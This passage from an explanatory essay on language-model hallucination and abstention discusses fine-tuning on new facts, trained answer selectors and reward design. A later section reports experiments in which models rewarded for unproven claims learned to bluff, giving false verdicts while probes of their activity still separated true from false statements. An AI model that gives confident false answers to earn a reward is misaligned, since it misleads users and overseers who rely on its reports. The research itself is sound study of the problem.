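Both shares are fractions of the whole training set. A model that learns every fact in the set should therefore reach about 44% on the test if all the facts were known, and about 36% if half were unknown. The harm also spread to new kinds of question, such as those about relationships the training set didn't cover, but the coefficient for unknown facts was smaller there, at −3.0.

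The most striking loss was on questions the model had reliably answered correctly before fine-tuning. A copy trained only on unknown facts for 50 passes got 55.8% of these questions right, while a copy trained for as long on facts the model partly knew got 97.5% right.

Gekhman and colleagues measured hallucination as a loss of accuracy on real questions, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model also became more likely to answer questions about invented things. Training on new facts made the model worse at using its existing knowledge, which d′ and c for abstention don't measure. Nothing suggests that the finance students forgot what they had known before their course.

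*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two explanations from later research. A fine-tuned model may respond to any unfamiliar question the way it learned to respond to those in its training data. Learning a new fact may also make the model more likely to produce the words of the answer in unrelated contexts. A student who applies a newly learned word to everything makes a comparable mistake, although the finance experiments didn't test for it.

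If a model answers unfamiliar questions the way it was trained to answer unfamiliar examples, then training it to answer those examples with "I don't know" should help. R-Tuning does this. Gekhman and colleagues found that two simpler measures, removing the unknown facts from the training data and stopping training early, each prevented most of the harm without lowering the best accuracy. Neither helps a developer who needs the model to learn the new facts.

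### Training the answerer or checking its answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate system to decide which of its answers to show. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared this with training the model itself to abstain. They tested Qwen3 14B on short trivia questions.

As a baseline, the researchers asked the untrained model whether each of its answers was true and used the probability it gave to the word "True" as its confidence. They used separate questions to adjust this confidence to match the share of right answers. They then kept only answers with confidence above a threshold of 65% or 85%.

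To build a better selector, they trained a small add-on to the model on 8,000 of its own answers, each marked right or wrong. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning to teach the model itself when to abstain. The table below shows the results per 100 trivia questions, averaged over the two thresholds. The reinforcement learning row shows the best-scoring of four versions.

| | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown |
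|---|---|---|
| Filter using the model's own confidence | 15.6 | 4.6 |
| Trained selector | 26.4 | 4.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 21.5 | 6.1 |

The selector showed many more right answers than the filter without showing more wrong ones. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the model's own confidence. These correspond to d′ values of about 1.5 and 1.1.

Terven and colleagues also tried using the 8,000 marked answers only to rescale the model's original confidence, which brought no improvement. Rescaling can move the criterion but can't change the answers' ranking, so the selector must have learned something about the answers that the original confidence missed.

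The selector was also better at telling right answers from wrong ones on Natural Questions, a dataset it hadn't trained on, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.65. But its confidence was now too high. With a confidence threshold of 65%, only 54% of the answers it showed were marked right, so under the study's scoring it would have done better to show none. Strict marking may explain part of this, since a partial check by hand found right answers that the automatic grader had rejected. Correcting those marks reduced the loss but didn't turn it into a gain.

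Better discrimination came with overconfidence on some questions, as it did with Stone and Opel's art history lecture. The old threshold may no longer suit those questions.

The poor results from reinforcement learning are weaker evidence. Results varied so much between repeated runs that none of the changes Terven and colleagues tested made a clear difference. They were also limited to 504 training questions per run. Wei and colleagues got much better results with a different setup.

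Terven and colleagues also point out that a harsher penalty has no effect until the model happens to abstain on one of its attempts at a question. Under their scoring, the penalty lowers the scores of right and wrong answers equally, and training compares scores only within the group of attempts. A student, by contrast, can understand an instruction that blanks are allowed without ever having left one. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and, according to Terven and colleagues, also found that models explored too few alternatives on open-ended tasks.

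### Where the comparison with people misleads

Even Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's intensive training gave each person only 2,200 questions, while each logic-puzzle model in Mohamadi and colleagues' study produced about 640,000 scored answers in a single run. A reward applied that often can change a model far more than any marking scheme changes a student. It can teach the model to hold back only when it is unsure, but it can also teach it to decline every question or to answer even when it doesn't know.

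Bottman and Oblomkov trained models under rewards that could favor bluffing. They used logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. If it doesn't follow, the model can prove this by listing everything that does. A valid list earned r points and a faulty one earned nothing. Claiming without proof that the statement follows always earned 0.6 points, even when the claim was false.

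The model's lists were valid 77% of the time, so honesty brought a higher reward on average only if r was above about 0.78 (0.77r > 0.6). With r at 0.83, two copies still gave the honest verdict on at least 94% of the puzzles at the end of training. With r at 0.62, the share of honest verdicts fell from 99% to zero.

Near the break-even point, the result depended on whether the model improved fast enough. With r at 0.74, honesty fell sharply in four runs but recovered as the model learned to write better lists. In four matching runs, the researchers rewarded honest verdicts at random, whether or not the lists were valid, while keeping the average rate the same. Better lists no longer increased the reward, and all four models ended up bluffing almost every time.

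They also tested whether these models could still distinguish the two kinds of puzzle. Before training, they had fitted a probe to read from the model's activity whether a statement followed. In the ten copies that ended up bluffing, the same probe still separated the puzzles with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99, even though the copies' answers had become false. Unlike the studies of internal signals described earlier, this experiment varied the reward for a false claim.

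The result fits bluffing, except that a person who bluffs is supposed to keep their private judgement unchanged. The probe's readings for false statements had moved so far towards "follows" that its original cut-off would now classify most of them as true in every copy. The model's activity still separated the two kinds of puzzle, but the readings for both had shifted, much as if the criterion had moved inside the model. The remaining separation doesn't show that the model is aware of the difference.

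The order of training also mattered. On harder puzzles, with a reward slightly below the break-even point, the share of honest verdicts from three fresh copies fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered only to between 20% and 47%. In copies first trained with a reward only for valid proofs, the share never fell below 67% under the same final reward. By the time bluffing could earn a reward, these copies had become good enough at proving their answers that it no longer gave them an advantage.

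A teacher has to rely on what a student says or writes, but a developer with access to a model's weights can read a signal from the model's activity and use it to decide whether to show an answer. The classifier that Nguyen and colleagues built for this purpose also improved these decisions in models with 27 to 35 billion parameters, larger than any in their main experiments. It doesn't change the model's habit of answering but can withhold the answers, which no measure against human overclaiming can do.
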